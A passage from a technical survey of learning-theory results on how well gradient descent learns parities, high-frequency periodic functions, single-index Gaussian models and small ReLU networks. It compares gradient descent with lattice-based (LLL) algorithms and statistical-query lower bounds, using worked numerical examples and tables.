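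Abbe and co-authors conjecture that SGD on regular fully connected networks needs about n^(leap−1) steps, or n if the leap is 1, to learn targets that depend on a fixed number of bits. The conjecture excludes exceptional choices of the coefficients, some of which make even a staircase hard to learn. They have proved it only for a subclass of targets on Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with some restrictions on the updates.

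Their experiments suggest that this holds more generally. They trained a network of 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with a target made up of nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned one product after another, and the error dropped each time, with plateaus in between. They also conjecture that reusing examples can reduce the number needed to about n^(leap/2), or n if that is larger.

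### Easier inputs and better ordering

Changing the inputs but not the target can also provide partial credit. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, use a distribution in which half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1. For odd k, the label of such an input equals each of its relevant bits, so every relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole distribution. A single gradient step is then enough to identify the relevant bits, and a network of size polynomial in k learns the parity in polynomially many steps. The theorem needs a very large n, since k can grow only like n^(1/10). A more basic limitation is that generating these inputs requires knowing the relevant bits in advance.

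When the bits are biased, each relevant bit correlates with the label, so the relevant bits can be found from far fewer examples. Suppose that every bit is +1 with probability 0.9 and that the label is a parity of ten bits. The covariance of the label with a bit is then 0.8⁹ − 0.8¹¹, or about 0.048, if the bit is relevant and zero otherwise. If n = 100, about 10,000 examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others. With unbiased bits, sign SGD needed on the order of 10¹⁴ examples for the same parity.

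Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) observed in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a fully connected network trained only on biased inputs still makes many mistakes on uniform ones. Biased inputs of 100 bits contain about ten −1s, while uniform inputs contain about 50, so the uniform inputs are very unlike its training data. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train first on biased inputs, to find the relevant bits, and then on uniform inputs. They prove that for even k this takes polynomial time, with an exponent that does not grow with k. The method also worked in experiments with parities of 20 out of 100 bits.

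Such a curriculum does not help with every target. Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions that compute one parity when few of the bits are +1 and an unrelated parity otherwise. Relevant bits found in the first stage may then be useless in the second. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy GD on fully connected networks fails to learn some function of this kind.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the curriculum learner also gets labels for inputs it chooses. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed this advantage by giving both learners the same data and changing only the order. A small fraction of the inputs have mostly +1s, and these can be picked out by counting the +1s, without knowing the target. If the first layer is trained on these inputs alone and the second layer is then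 trained on all the data, about n steps are enough to learn a k-parity for any fixed k.

If k is at least 6 and the fraction of easy inputs is on the order of 1/n⁴, noisy SGD on shuffled data needs at least about n² steps to beat chance by a constant margin with any network of about n parameters. For n = 100, that fraction is one in 100 million, and the lower bound also assumes batches of around 10¹⁶ examples. In the experiments, the easy-first order had an advantage in a broader range of settings, so the advantage does not seem to depend on these extreme conditions.

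### Features learned and features fixed in advance

Gradient training on parities looks poor next to elimination but much better than methods that do not learn features. A fixed-feature method starts with a list of functions of the input, fixed before any data is used, and learns only how to weight and add them. One example is the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. It needs on the order of n² examples to learn the XOR of two bits, while Glasgow's network needs about n. For a three-bit staircase, any kernel method needs about n³ examples and SGD needs about n.

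On Daniely and Malach's distributions, the gap is exponential in k, because a fixed-feature method needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. This result and the others assume particular input distributions, but *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves a separation in which the network succeeds under every input distribution. The targets are ORs of m conjunctions, each on its own block of m² bits. A two-layer ReLU network takes one noisy sign-SGD step on its hidden layer and then trains only its output weights. It reaches any fixed small error in time exponential in about m^(2/3), while any fixed list of features that can represent all the targets must have length exponential in m.

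For large m, the list is longer than any fixed power of the network's training time. The proven training time is superpolynomial in the number of input bits, m³, so this method does not efficiently PAC-learn the class. Barzilai's network also has a separate group of hidden units for each block, so it does not have to learn which bits belong together.

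## High-frequency periodic functions: lattice reduction against gradient descent

Parities have a counterpart on real-valued inputs. If s is the number of ones in the hidden subset, the ±1 label of a parity is cos(πs), a wave that depends on a hidden sum. Now let the input x consist of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The hidden direction w is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d measures how far x lies along it. The label is

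cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩),

where the frequency γ is the number of full waves per unit of distance along w. The learner has to predict this label better than any constant does, and it can do so by finding w. The sign of w doesn't matter, because the cosine of a number and of its negative are the same.

Results about this class let γ grow with d. With d = 100 and γ = 2√d = 20, ⟨w, x⟩ lies between −2 and 2 for about 95% of inputs, and the label goes through 80 full waves over that range. A small error in the learner's direction therefore puts its predictions out of phase with the labels. An error of half a degree reduces the correlation between them to about 0.55. At three degrees the correlation is below one in a billion, so an almost correct direction is nearly as useless as an almost correct subset is for a parity.

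### Why the gradient carries so little signal

As with parities, what matters is how strongly the label correlates with g(x), the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. Take the simplest case, where g depends only on the sum ⟨v, x⟩ that one hidden unit computes. Even among inputs with the same value of this sum, ⟨w, x⟩ still varies, unless v and w are parallel. The label then goes through many waves, whose positive and negative halves almost cancel. If r is the cosine of the angle between v and w, this averaging multiplies the signal by

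e^(−2π²γ²(1 − r²)).

For γ = 20 and a random v in 100 dimensions, this factor is almost always below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

A deeper network could have derivatives that oscillate themselves. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, covers this case with a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. The target occupies only small regions around γw and −γw. The function g has a fixed total squared size to divide among all waves, so for most hidden directions very little of it falls in those regions. Averaged over random w, the target-dependent part of the gradient has a squared length on the order of

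G²e^(−c·min(d, γ²)),

where G is the gradient scale and c a positive constant. The bound holds for every architecture, for every periodic function in place of the cosine, and for mixtures of Gaussians as inputs.

To show from this that training fails, Shamir lets an adversary change each gradient by a small amount ε, about the cube root of the bound. Then, for any probability p, up to p/ε training steps give the same result for all but a fraction p of the hidden directions.

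The difficulty comes from tiny gradients rather than bad local minima. In one of Shamir's examples, the learner fits a single cosine with adjustable weights to a target with weights (2, 2). The loss has a maximum at the origin, two global minima at the target and its negative, and no other critical points. But at a distance of 2 from the nearer minimum, the gradient towards it is only about 4 × 10⁻³³. Rescaling the gradient to a normal length would help only if training computed it precisely enough to register a value this small.

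### A modest network can represent the wave

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate a cosine wave with many short straight pieces. For γ = 20, about 3,200 hidden units are enough to stay within 0.02 of the cosine whenever ⟨w, x⟩ is between −5 and 5. All but about one input in 1.7 million fall in that range.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) proved that some functions are hard for SQ algorithms to learn even though small networks compute them exactly. Each function sums a hidden subset of n real inputs and feeds the sum into a wave made of sigmoid units, which are smoothed on-off switches. Sharper switches give shorter waves, and at sharpness s the network needs only about s√n hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. An SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to do noticeably better than a constant prediction, even if the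 answers to its queries are as accurate as averages over s²n examples.

Unlike Shamir's result, this one covers every loss function and doesn't need an exponentially small tolerance. Its weakness is that it holds only up to a limited accuracy. With n = 100 and s = 10, the bound applies to averages over about 10,000 examples, up to a constant factor, but not to much larger batches.

Song, Vempala and colleagues also trained networks on their waves, with 50, 100 or 200 inputs and 50,000 training examples. They tried one, two and four hidden layers, several learning rates and several batch sizes, and reported the best test error. Once s√n reached about 5, even the best network did no better than a constant function. At that point, if the inputs are Gaussian and the hidden subset contains half of them, one standard deviation of the hidden sum covers slightly less than one full wave. So in practice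 training failed at frequencies far below γ = 20.

### Recovering the direction with LLL

The LLL algorithm finds short vectors in a lattice in polynomial time. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, used it to learn the cosine from d + 1 examples (xᵢ, zᵢ), if the labels are exact:

1. Undo the cosine. For each label, compute aᵢ = arccos(zᵢ)/(2π), a number between 0 and ½. Then γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = εᵢaᵢ + Kᵢ, where the sign εᵢ (+1 or −1) and the whole number of waves Kᵢ are unknown.
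2. Eliminate w. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of all λᵢxᵢ is zero. The same combination of the values γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is also zero, which means that Σεᵢ(λᵢaᵢ) + ΣKᵢλᵢ = 0. The learner knows every λᵢ and λᵢaᵢ, so only the integers εᵢ and Kᵢ are missing.
3. Find the integers. Build a lattice in which each vector stands for one choice of integers. One coordinate is the value of the sum in step 2 multiplied by a huge constant, and the others record the integers. Any choice that violates the equation gives a very long vector, so a short vector must consist of small integers that satisfy it. LLL finds such a vector.
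4. Solve for w. With the signs and integers known, step 1 gives ordinary linear equations, and d of them determine γw up to its sign.

A one-dimensional example shows how the integers fit together. Suppose the hidden number γw is 3.3 and the inputs are 1 and √2. The products are 3.3 and about 4.6669, so undoing the cosine gives 0.3 and 0.3331, the distances to the nearest integers. Because √2 · 1 − 1 · √2 = 0, we can take λ₁ = √2 and λ₂ = −1. The known numbers are then 0.4243, −0.3331, 1.4142 and −1, and the integers 1, −1, 3 and 5 satisfy the equation:

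0.4243 + 0.3331 + 3 × 1.4142 − 5 = 0.

The first input therefore has sign +1 and three whole waves, which recovers 3.3. In one dimension, a learner could find these integers by trial and error, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the dimension d.

The method needs only one more example than a learner that sees ⟨w, x⟩ directly. It also solves phase retrieval, where the learner sees the absolute value of ⟨w, x⟩ but not its sign. Andoni and co-authors had already done this with a similar algorithm in 2017.

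However, the labels must be very precise. LLL may return a vector about 2ᵈ times longer than the shortest one, so every integer relation with coefficients up to that size must be a multiple of the right one. There are roughly 2^(2d²) combinations of such coefficients, and if the numbers had far fewer than d² binary digits, some of these combinations would form relations by accident. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that, at sufficient precision, Gaussian inputs almost never produce such accidental relations.

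Song, Zadik and Bruna prove that LLL succeeds when the error in each label is at most e^(−(d ln d)³). For d = 10 this is about 10⁻⁵³⁰⁰, while an ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits. The running time is polynomial, but the standard bound for LLL on numbers with on the order of d³ digits grows like d¹⁵. The result therefore separates LLL from gradient descent in theory, but this proof doesn't give a practical way to learn waves from ordinary data.

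### What label noise does to the problem

Song, Zadik and Bruna also analyzed larger label errors. An adversary may choose the error in each label, up to a maximum size of β.

| Largest error β | Polynomial time | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| at most e^(−(d ln d)³) | learnable from d + 1 examples | learnable |
| e^(−dᶜ), with c between 0 and 1 | no method known; conjectured hard | learnable |
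| one over a polynomial in d | as hard as worst-case lattice problems if γ ≥ 2√d | learnable |
| a constant up to about 0.0001 | at least as hard as the row above | learnable from about d log γ examples |
| 1 or more | impossible | impossible |

The last row is trivial, since an adversary with β = 1 can change every label to 0. For small constant errors, an exhaustive search works. It covers the sphere of possible directions with a fine grid, counts how many of the labels each direction on the grid could have produced, and picks the direction with the highest count. For d = 10 and γ = 2√d, the grid has more than 10³⁰ points. But the search needs only a small number of examples, so the data contain enough information, and the difficulty in the middle rows is computational and not statistical.

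The hardness proof starts from continuous learning with errors, a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and co-authors introduced in 2021. Each input x is paired with a number, made by adding a little Gaussian noise to γ⟨w, x⟩ and keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which the second number is random. The cosine of 2π times the number is the periodic label with a small error, because dropping the whole-number part doesn't change the cosine. A successful learner would therefore solve the task. After training on some of the pairs, it would beat a constant prediction on the others if the pairs were genuine, but could not do so if the second number were random.

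Bruna and co-authors had shown that an efficient method for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice to within a factor polynomial in d. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and the security of lattice-based encryption depends on it. LLL does not contradict this belief, because its guarantee is much weaker. In 100 dimensions, LLL guarantees a vector within a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, of the shortest, while a polynomial factor such as d² is only 10,000. The assumption is also relatively mild, since it requires the problem to be hard only for some lattices, not for typical ones.

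The result applies to every learning algorithm, whatever kind of hypothesis it outputs. The random errors that the reduction produces are enough for the result to hold, so the noise need not be adversarial. Therefore, if the lattice assumption holds, the separation from gradient descent exists only when the labels are nearly exact, much as with parities.

### Clustering with the same method

The same idea works on a problem without labels. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, consider points in d dimensions that lie on two parallel flat sheets. Each point's coordinate along a hidden direction u is exactly +1 or −1, and its coordinates in all other directions are Gaussian. The learner must find u and determine which sheet each point is on.

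Any d + 1 points have a nontrivial linear combination that equals zero. The same combination of their hidden coordinates is also zero, so the ±1 values form an integer relation among the combination's known coefficients, and LLL can find it. Earlier efficient methods needed about d² points. Ordinary linear algebra works with that many, because each point gives the equation ⟨u, x⟩² = 1, which is linear in the d(d + 1)/2 products of pairs of coordinates of u. For d = 100, LLL reduces the requirement from thousands of points to 101. No method can recover u from d − 1 points, even given which sheet each point is on.

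Researchers had reason to think that efficient algorithms need about d² data points, because they had proved that two large families of methods, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares relaxations, fail with substantially fewer. According to Zadik and colleagues, efficient algorithms had previously been known to beat such bounds only on problems involving exact linear equations, and the algorithm was always Gaussian elimination.

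The known SQ bounds concern sheets with some thickness, so this is not a new separation from SQ algorithms. The LLL method needs sheets whose thickness is zero or extremely close to it. If the thickness is one over a polynomial in d, a version of the problem with many equally spaced sheets is as hard as the lattice problem above.

### Plain SGD fails too

Shamir's result and SQ bounds assume adversarial errors, so they don't prove that ordinary SGD on single examples fails, even on a standard network. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* proves such failures for two-layer networks when the only noise comes from random sampling.

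The target sin(√d⟨w, x⟩) has frequency γ = √d/(2π). LLL can learn it from exact labels. Replacing each label z with 1 − 2z² gives cos(2√d⟨w, x⟩), from which LLL recovers w up to sign. Any nonzero original label then determines the sign.

The network adds up the outputs of m hidden units, whose weights start as independent Gaussians of variance 1/d. Each SGD step uses one fresh example, the correlation loss and a learning rate of at most 1/d. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2m·e^(−d^(1/3)), the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value during the first e^(d^(1/3)) steps, relative to the size of the units' outputs. The activation function can be ReLU, a sigmoid, several others or even a sine, which gives every hidden unit the same form as the target.

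The proof compares training with a random walk. For a hidden unit with weights v, the gradient on an example with input x is a·x, where the number a depends on the label and the unit's response. After many steps, v is its starting value plus a weighted sum of the inputs seen so far. If the numbers a were fixed in advance, this sum would be equally likely to point in any direction, and the cosine of its angle with w would typically be about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000.

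In real training a depends on x and on everything that happened before, so the walk could drift towards w. Two facts prevent this:

- The population gradient is tiny as long as v is poorly aligned with w, because the waves cancel. If the cosine of the angle is r, the gradient is at most (1 + √d)e^(−d(1 − r²)/2). For d = 1,000 and r = 0.1, this is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.
- No single step dominates the walk. The squared length of v grows by about d times the average of a² per step, while movement along w depends on the largest value of a². If these two values are of similar size, movement in all the other directions keeps the alignment near 1/√d.

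The gradient condition number κ is the largest value of a² divided by its average. For a ReLU unit on this target, a² is at most 1. Its average is about ¼, because the squared sine averages ½ and the unit is active for half the inputs. So κ is about 4. If the gradient were zero except on one example in a million, κ would be at least a million, and a few unusual inputs could determine the direction of v.

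This argument is a special case of a theorem by Barzilai and Shamir. Random steps along a hidden direction add up to a distance proportional to the square root of their number, while a steady pull adds up in proportion to the number itself, so a pull of size q needs about 1/q² steps to stand out from the random motion. They prove a bound of this form for any network with a linear first layer, including deep networks, and for targets that depend on a few hidden directions. With a different estimate of the pull, the theorem also gives polynomial lower bounds for smoother targets.

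For general networks, however, the theorem assumes a moderate κ and an input dimension larger than roughly the square of the first layer's width. Neither restriction applies to two-layer networks with the correlation loss. Their hidden units do not influence one another, so Barzilai and Shamir can bound κ for each unit separately and allow any width polynomial in d.

The theorem for periodic targets does not cover the squared loss, under which the units influence one another. It also does not cover learning rates above 1/d, repeated passes over the same data, or specially chosen initial weights. Barzilai and Shamir prove it only for batches of one, but they expect the argument to extend to small batches with the same bound on the number of examples.

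The guaranteed number of steps is also modest at ordinary sizes, about 22,000 for d = 1,000 and 485 million for d = 8,000, and the theorem holds only above some unspecified dimension. The proof also works with any power below ½ in place of ⅓, which for d = 1,000 would allow up to about 5 × 10¹³ steps. A pull this weak would take far longer than that to have a noticeable effect, so the limit comes from the method of proof, which has to control the random walk over the whole run.

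## Functions of one hidden direction: polynomial gaps in sample size

Periodic functions are hard for gradient descent when their frequency grows with the input dimension. If the function stays fixed as the dimension grows, SGD finds the hidden direction in polynomial time, and what matters is how much data it wastes. The target is now

φ(⟨u, x⟩),

where x is Gaussian as before, u is the hidden direction, again of length 1, and the link function φ does not depend on d. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Write z for the hidden coordinate ⟨u, x⟩, which is itself a standard Gaussian number. A learner with unlimited time can find u from on the order of d examples by searching through all directions, as Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, show.

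### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian inputs what parities do for random bits. Any two of them are uncorrelated, and weighted sums of them make up every function of z with finite variance. The first five are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The information exponent k* of φ is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of φ(z)Heₖ(z) is not zero. The ReLU and sigmoid functions have exponent 1. The functions z² and |z| have exponent 2, because they are symmetric and therefore uncorrelated with z. The cubic z³ has exponent 1 because it equals He₃ + 3He₁, but z³ − 3z is He₃ itself and has exponent 3.

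Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that this number determines how many examples one-pass SGD needs when it uses each example for a single step. They train one unit φ(⟨w, x⟩) with the same φ as the target, and rescale w to length 1 after every step. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of d examples are enough if k* is 1 or 2, and d^(k*−1) if k* is 3 or more. They also proved that SGD cannot succeed with substantially fewer.

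### Why a random start is slow

Let r = ⟨w, u⟩ be the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the hidden one. At a random start it is about 1/√d in size. Different Hermite polynomials remain uncorrelated when one is evaluated along w and the other along u, while two of the same degree k satisfy

E[Heₖ(⟨w, x⟩)Heₖ(⟨u, x⟩)] = k!·rᵏ.

When r is small, the correlation between the unit and the target is roughly proportional to r^(k*), and the gradient pulls w towards u with a strength proportional to r^(k*−1). But the gradient on a single example is a multiple of x, which has length about √d and lies nearly all in irrelevant directions.

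The irrelevant part of the gradient makes w longer, and rescaling w to length 1 then reduces r. If the pull is s and the gradient has typical length N, a step with learning rate γ adds γs to r and subtracts about γ²N²r/2. With the best learning rate, r grows by s²/(2rN²) per example, which is proportional to r^(2k*−3)/d. When k* is at least 3, r therefore needs on the order of d^(k*−1) examples to grow from 1/√d to a value well away from zero. After that, about d more examples are enough, so SGD uses almost all of its data in the first phase. In experiments by Ben Arous and colleagues with z³ − 3z and d = 3,000, SGD used most of 90 million examples to reach a noticeable correlation. When it started at r = 0.5, it converged within 1.5 million.

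For z³ − 3z at d = 1,000, a random start has r ≈ 0.03. With the correlation loss, the pull is 18r², or about 0.018, while a single gradient has a typical length of about 330. For the plain cubic z³, the pull would be 9, about 500 times as strong. For z³ − 3z, the formula gives about d²/3, or 330,000 examples, assuming the best learning rate at every step and ignoring random fluctuations. The information limit is on the order of 1,000 examples.

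An exponent of 3 requires an exact cancellation, and z³ − 2.9z, which narrowly misses it, has an exponent of 1. But the leftover correlation adds only 0.01 to the pull, so at d = 1,000 the start is almost as slow as it is with an exponent of 3.

The proof by Ben Arous and colleagues relies on the rescaling and on small learning rates. Barzilai and Shamir remove both restrictions in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. A corollary of their random-walk theorem is that ordinary one-example SGD on a two-layer network also needs about d^(k*−1) examples, or d if k* is 1, before its loss changes noticeably. This holds for learning rates up to about 1/√d. The corollary uses the correlation loss and requires a bounded target, so it covers z²e^(−z²) but not z³ − 3z. The exponent of z²e^(−z²) is 4, so SGD needs about d³ examples to learn it, or a billion at d = 1,000.

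### Changing the labels first

Transforming the labels can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose y = z³ − 3z and the learner squares every label. The label y is uncorrelated with z² − 1, but the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, so squaring lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. It also leads to a spectral algorithm, because the average of the matrix y²(xxᵀ − I) over the examples approaches 36uuᵀ, whose top eigenvector is u up to sign.

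For this target, a threshold works even better. When z is between −2 and 2, so is z³ − 3z. A label above 2 therefore means z is above 2, and a label below −2 means z is below −2. The learner can replace these labels with +1 and −1, set all others to 0, and average the product of the new label and x. With 20,000 examples at d = 1,000, only about 900 labels are nonzero, but the average has a cosine of about 0.91 with u. In 2020, Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka used thresholds to learn every polynomial of one hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

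Correlational SQ (CSQ) algorithms cannot transform the labels. By the usual conversion from tolerance to examples, any efficient CSQ algorithm needs about d^(k*/2) examples. For the cubic, this is about d^1.5, or 32,000 when d = 1,000. One-pass SGD needs more than that, so the inability to transform labels can explain only part of its disadvantage.

### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, removed that part. Their version of SGD replaces the loss at w with its average over points reached by moving a distance λ from w in a random direction perpendicular to w, then rescaling to length 1. This takes no additional data, because the learner averages the loss of the same example over different weights. The noise from one example varies irregularly between these points, so averaging reduces it more than it reduces the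 signal.

With smoothing, one-pass SGD needs about d^(k*−1)/λ^(2k*−4) examples, and the proof allows λ up to d^(1/4). At λ = d^(1/4), the number of examples is about d^(k*/2), which matches the CSQ bound. For the cubic at d = 1,000, this λ is about 5.6, and smoothing improves the squared signal-to-noise ratio at the start by a factor of 1,000. The advantage shrinks as r grows and disappears at r ≈ 0.18, so the total number of examples falls by a factor of about 32. In experiments with exponents 3, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 dimensions, the number of examples grew roughly as d^(k*/2). The paper conjectures that, with the right learning rate and batch size, the noise of small-batch SGD could smooth the loss in the same way without any change to the algorithm.

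The exponents k* − 1 and k*/2 are the same as in tensor PCA, because labels and inputs can be combined into a noisy tensor whose signal is a product of k* copies of u. A method called partial trace extracts a first guess from this tensor. For the cubic, the guess is the average of

y(|x|² − d − 2)x,

which approaches 6u. With 32,000 examples at d = 1,000, its cosine with u is only about 0.29, but that is nine times the value at a random start. A method called tensor power iteration then improves the guess v by replacing it with the average of y[(⟨v, x⟩² − 1)x − 2⟨v, x⟩v], scaled to length 1. This average approaches 6r²u, where r is now the cosine of v with u. A few rounds, each with as many fresh examples, bring the cosine above 0.8.

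### Using each example twice

Reusing data lets SGD go beyond the limits of CSQ algorithms, which smoothing does not. The argument that GD on the squared loss makes only correlational queries assumes that the current weights do not depend on the current batch. Ordinary training violates this assumption whenever it makes more than one pass over its data.

Take a single unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) that starts at w = 0, and apply two steps of SGD with the correlation loss to the same example (x, y). The first step adds γσ′(0)y·x to w. When the unit sees x again, its input is γσ′(0)y|x|². Since |x|² is about d, a learning rate γ of about 1/d makes this input roughly cy for some constant c. The second step therefore adds

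γ·y·σ′(cy)·x.

The label now appears inside σ′, so the step contains powers of y, much as if the learner had transformed the labels. For the cubic, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324, and the term with y³ moves w towards u. A fresh example does not have this effect because its inner product with x is only about √d, so at d = 1,000 the stored label affects its gradient about 30 times less.

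*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for z³ − 3z with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. Two GD steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with u, while steps on fresh batches produced none. For He₄, neither method succeeds in any fixed number of steps as d grows. He₄ is even, so every function of its labels is also even and uncorrelated with z. The exponent can therefore fall only to 2. At that exponent the pull is proportional to r, so r takes a number of rounds proportional to log d to grow from 1/√d to a constant.

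With that many rounds, targets that are even functions also become learnable. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, analyze a method that takes a trial step on an example, computes the gradient for the same example at the trial point, and applies that gradient to the original weights. They prove that it reaches a noticeable correlation with u for every polynomial φ from at most about d(log d)² examples. In their experiments, it learned He₃ and He₄ in times consistent with d and d log d, whereas one-pass SGD needs about d² and d³. They expect reuse across ordinary training epochs to work the same way, but their proof covers only consecutive gradients on one example.

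*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can go beyond a noticeable correlation and reach small test error on any polynomial φ, again from d examples times a power of log d. This refutes a conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reuse could reduce the number of examples needed only to about d^(k*/2).

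The training procedure in this proof is unusual. It updates the first layer before the second, partly undoes each pair of steps to keep training stable, and uses activation functions that have random coefficients and a degree that depends on the target's. The constant also grows exponentially with the degree. However, Lee and colleagues observed the same contrast in a more ordinary network with 1,024 ReLU units. GD on a fixed training set learned z³ − 3z from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while one-pass SGD failed to find the direction even when given on the order of d² examples.

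### The generative exponent

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent g* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. They prove that efficient SQ algorithms need about d^(g*/2) examples, or d if g* is 1, and that partial trace on suitably transformed labels succeeds with that many. If a standard conjecture about low-degree polynomials is true, the same lower bound holds for all efficient algorithms that tolerate some noise.

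The information exponent can be much larger than the generative exponent g*. Suppose the label is zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The label's average is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite and correlational queries reveal nothing about the hidden direction. But the average of the squared label is z², so g* is 2. For a polynomial φ without noise, g* is 2 if φ is even and 1 otherwise.

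No transformation of the label lowers the exponent of z²e^(−z²) below 4, so its generative exponent is 4. Almost every label can come from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. A label of 0.3, for example, means that z² is about 0.49 with probability 60% and about 1.78 with probability 40%, which gives an average of about 1. The average is exactly 1 for every label, so no function of the label correlates with z² − 1. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth, bounded link functions with any generative exponent.

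When labels are ±1, the two exponents are always equal, because any function of such a label has the form a + by and transforming it changes nothing. For example, suppose the label is +1 when z is above 1.177 or between −1.177 and 0, and −1 otherwise. The threshold 1.177 is √(2 ln 2) rounded, the value at which the label has zero correlation with z, and both exponents are 3. Efficient SQ algorithms then need about d^1.5 examples, however they process the labels.

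The same distinction matters when the label depends on three hidden coordinates, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Both z₁z₂z₃ and its sign have information exponent 3. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that reusing examples makes the product learnable in about d log d steps, while its sign, a Gaussian version of a 3-bit parity, stays hard. Adding He₄(z₁) to the sign creates a staircase whose first step is learning the direction of z₁. One-pass SGD cannot use this staircase because it learns He₄ itself slowly. In 2025 Damian, Lee and Bruna extended the generative exponent to several hidden directions in *The Generative Leap*.

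### The gaps that remain

The table gives the number of examples at d = 1,000, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| | z³ − 3z | z²e^(−z²) |
|---|---|---|
| Information exponent | 3 | 4 |
| Generative exponent | 1 | 4 |
| Information limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best efficient SQ algorithm | 1,000 | 1 million |
| SGD with reused batches, proven rate | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| One-pass SGD with smoothing | 32,000 | 1 million |
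| Plain one-pass SGD | 1 million | 1 billion |

For the cubic, gradient descent appears to do worse than other algorithms only because the slow method uses each example once. The fast method, which reuses examples, is also a gradient method. A kernel method with fixed features that treat all directions alike does much worse, needing about d³ examples, or a billion when d = 1,000.

For z²e^(−z²), plain one-pass SGD needs about d times as many examples as the best SQ algorithm, and smoothing removes this gap. For reused batches, Lee and colleagues prove that d^(g*−1) examples are enough when g* is at least 2, but this is only an upper bound, so fewer may suffice. The remaining factor of 1,000 between the best efficient algorithm and the information limit applies to all SQ algorithms. If the low-degree conjecture holds, this factor comes from computational hardness rather than a weakness of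 gradients. Algorithms that need nearly exact labels can avoid it, as LLL does for periodic functions.

Label noise can also reopen gaps between the number of examples that efficient algorithms need and the information limit. In noisy phase retrieval, both numbers are proportional to d, but all known efficient algorithms are believed to need more examples by a constant factor. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can create much larger gaps even in settings that look favorable, and that the same mechanism makes it hard to tell several hidden directions apart.

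## Small neural networks as the thing to be learned

Suppose that a small neural network produced the labels. A network of modest size then fits the data perfectly, so one might expect gradient descent to find one that does. The inputs are again d independent standard Gaussian numbers. With one hidden layer of k ReLU units, the target is

f(x) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_kσ(⟨w_k, x⟩),

where σ is the ReLU function, the vectors wᵢ have length 1 and the output weights aᵢ may be positive or negative. The units have no biases, so each one switches on exactly when ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is positive. If the output weights are bounded, polynomially many examples determine f to small error, so any difficulty is computational.

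### Networks that do not correlate with one another

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, built networks that behave like parities. Choose s of the d coordinates, with s even. The network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ˢ ways to put plus and minus signs on these coordinates. Each unit adds up the signed coordinates and divides by √s, and its output weight is the product of its signs. For s = 2, the four units together compute

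√2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min(|x₁|, |x₂|).

Changing the sign of any one of the chosen coordinates changes the sign of the network's output, as it does for a parity. Since each Gaussian coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, networks on different subsets are uncorrelated, as different parities are. With 64 units and 100 coordinates, the subset size s is 6, and there are about 1.2 billion such networks.

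The gradient signal is again spread across all the candidates. Goel and colleagues prove that a correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm needs at least d^(Ω(log k)) queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log k)). This lower bound is superpolynomial if k grows polynomially with d, and it applies to gradient descent (GD) on the squared loss with population gradients and ordinary noise, however large the trained network is.

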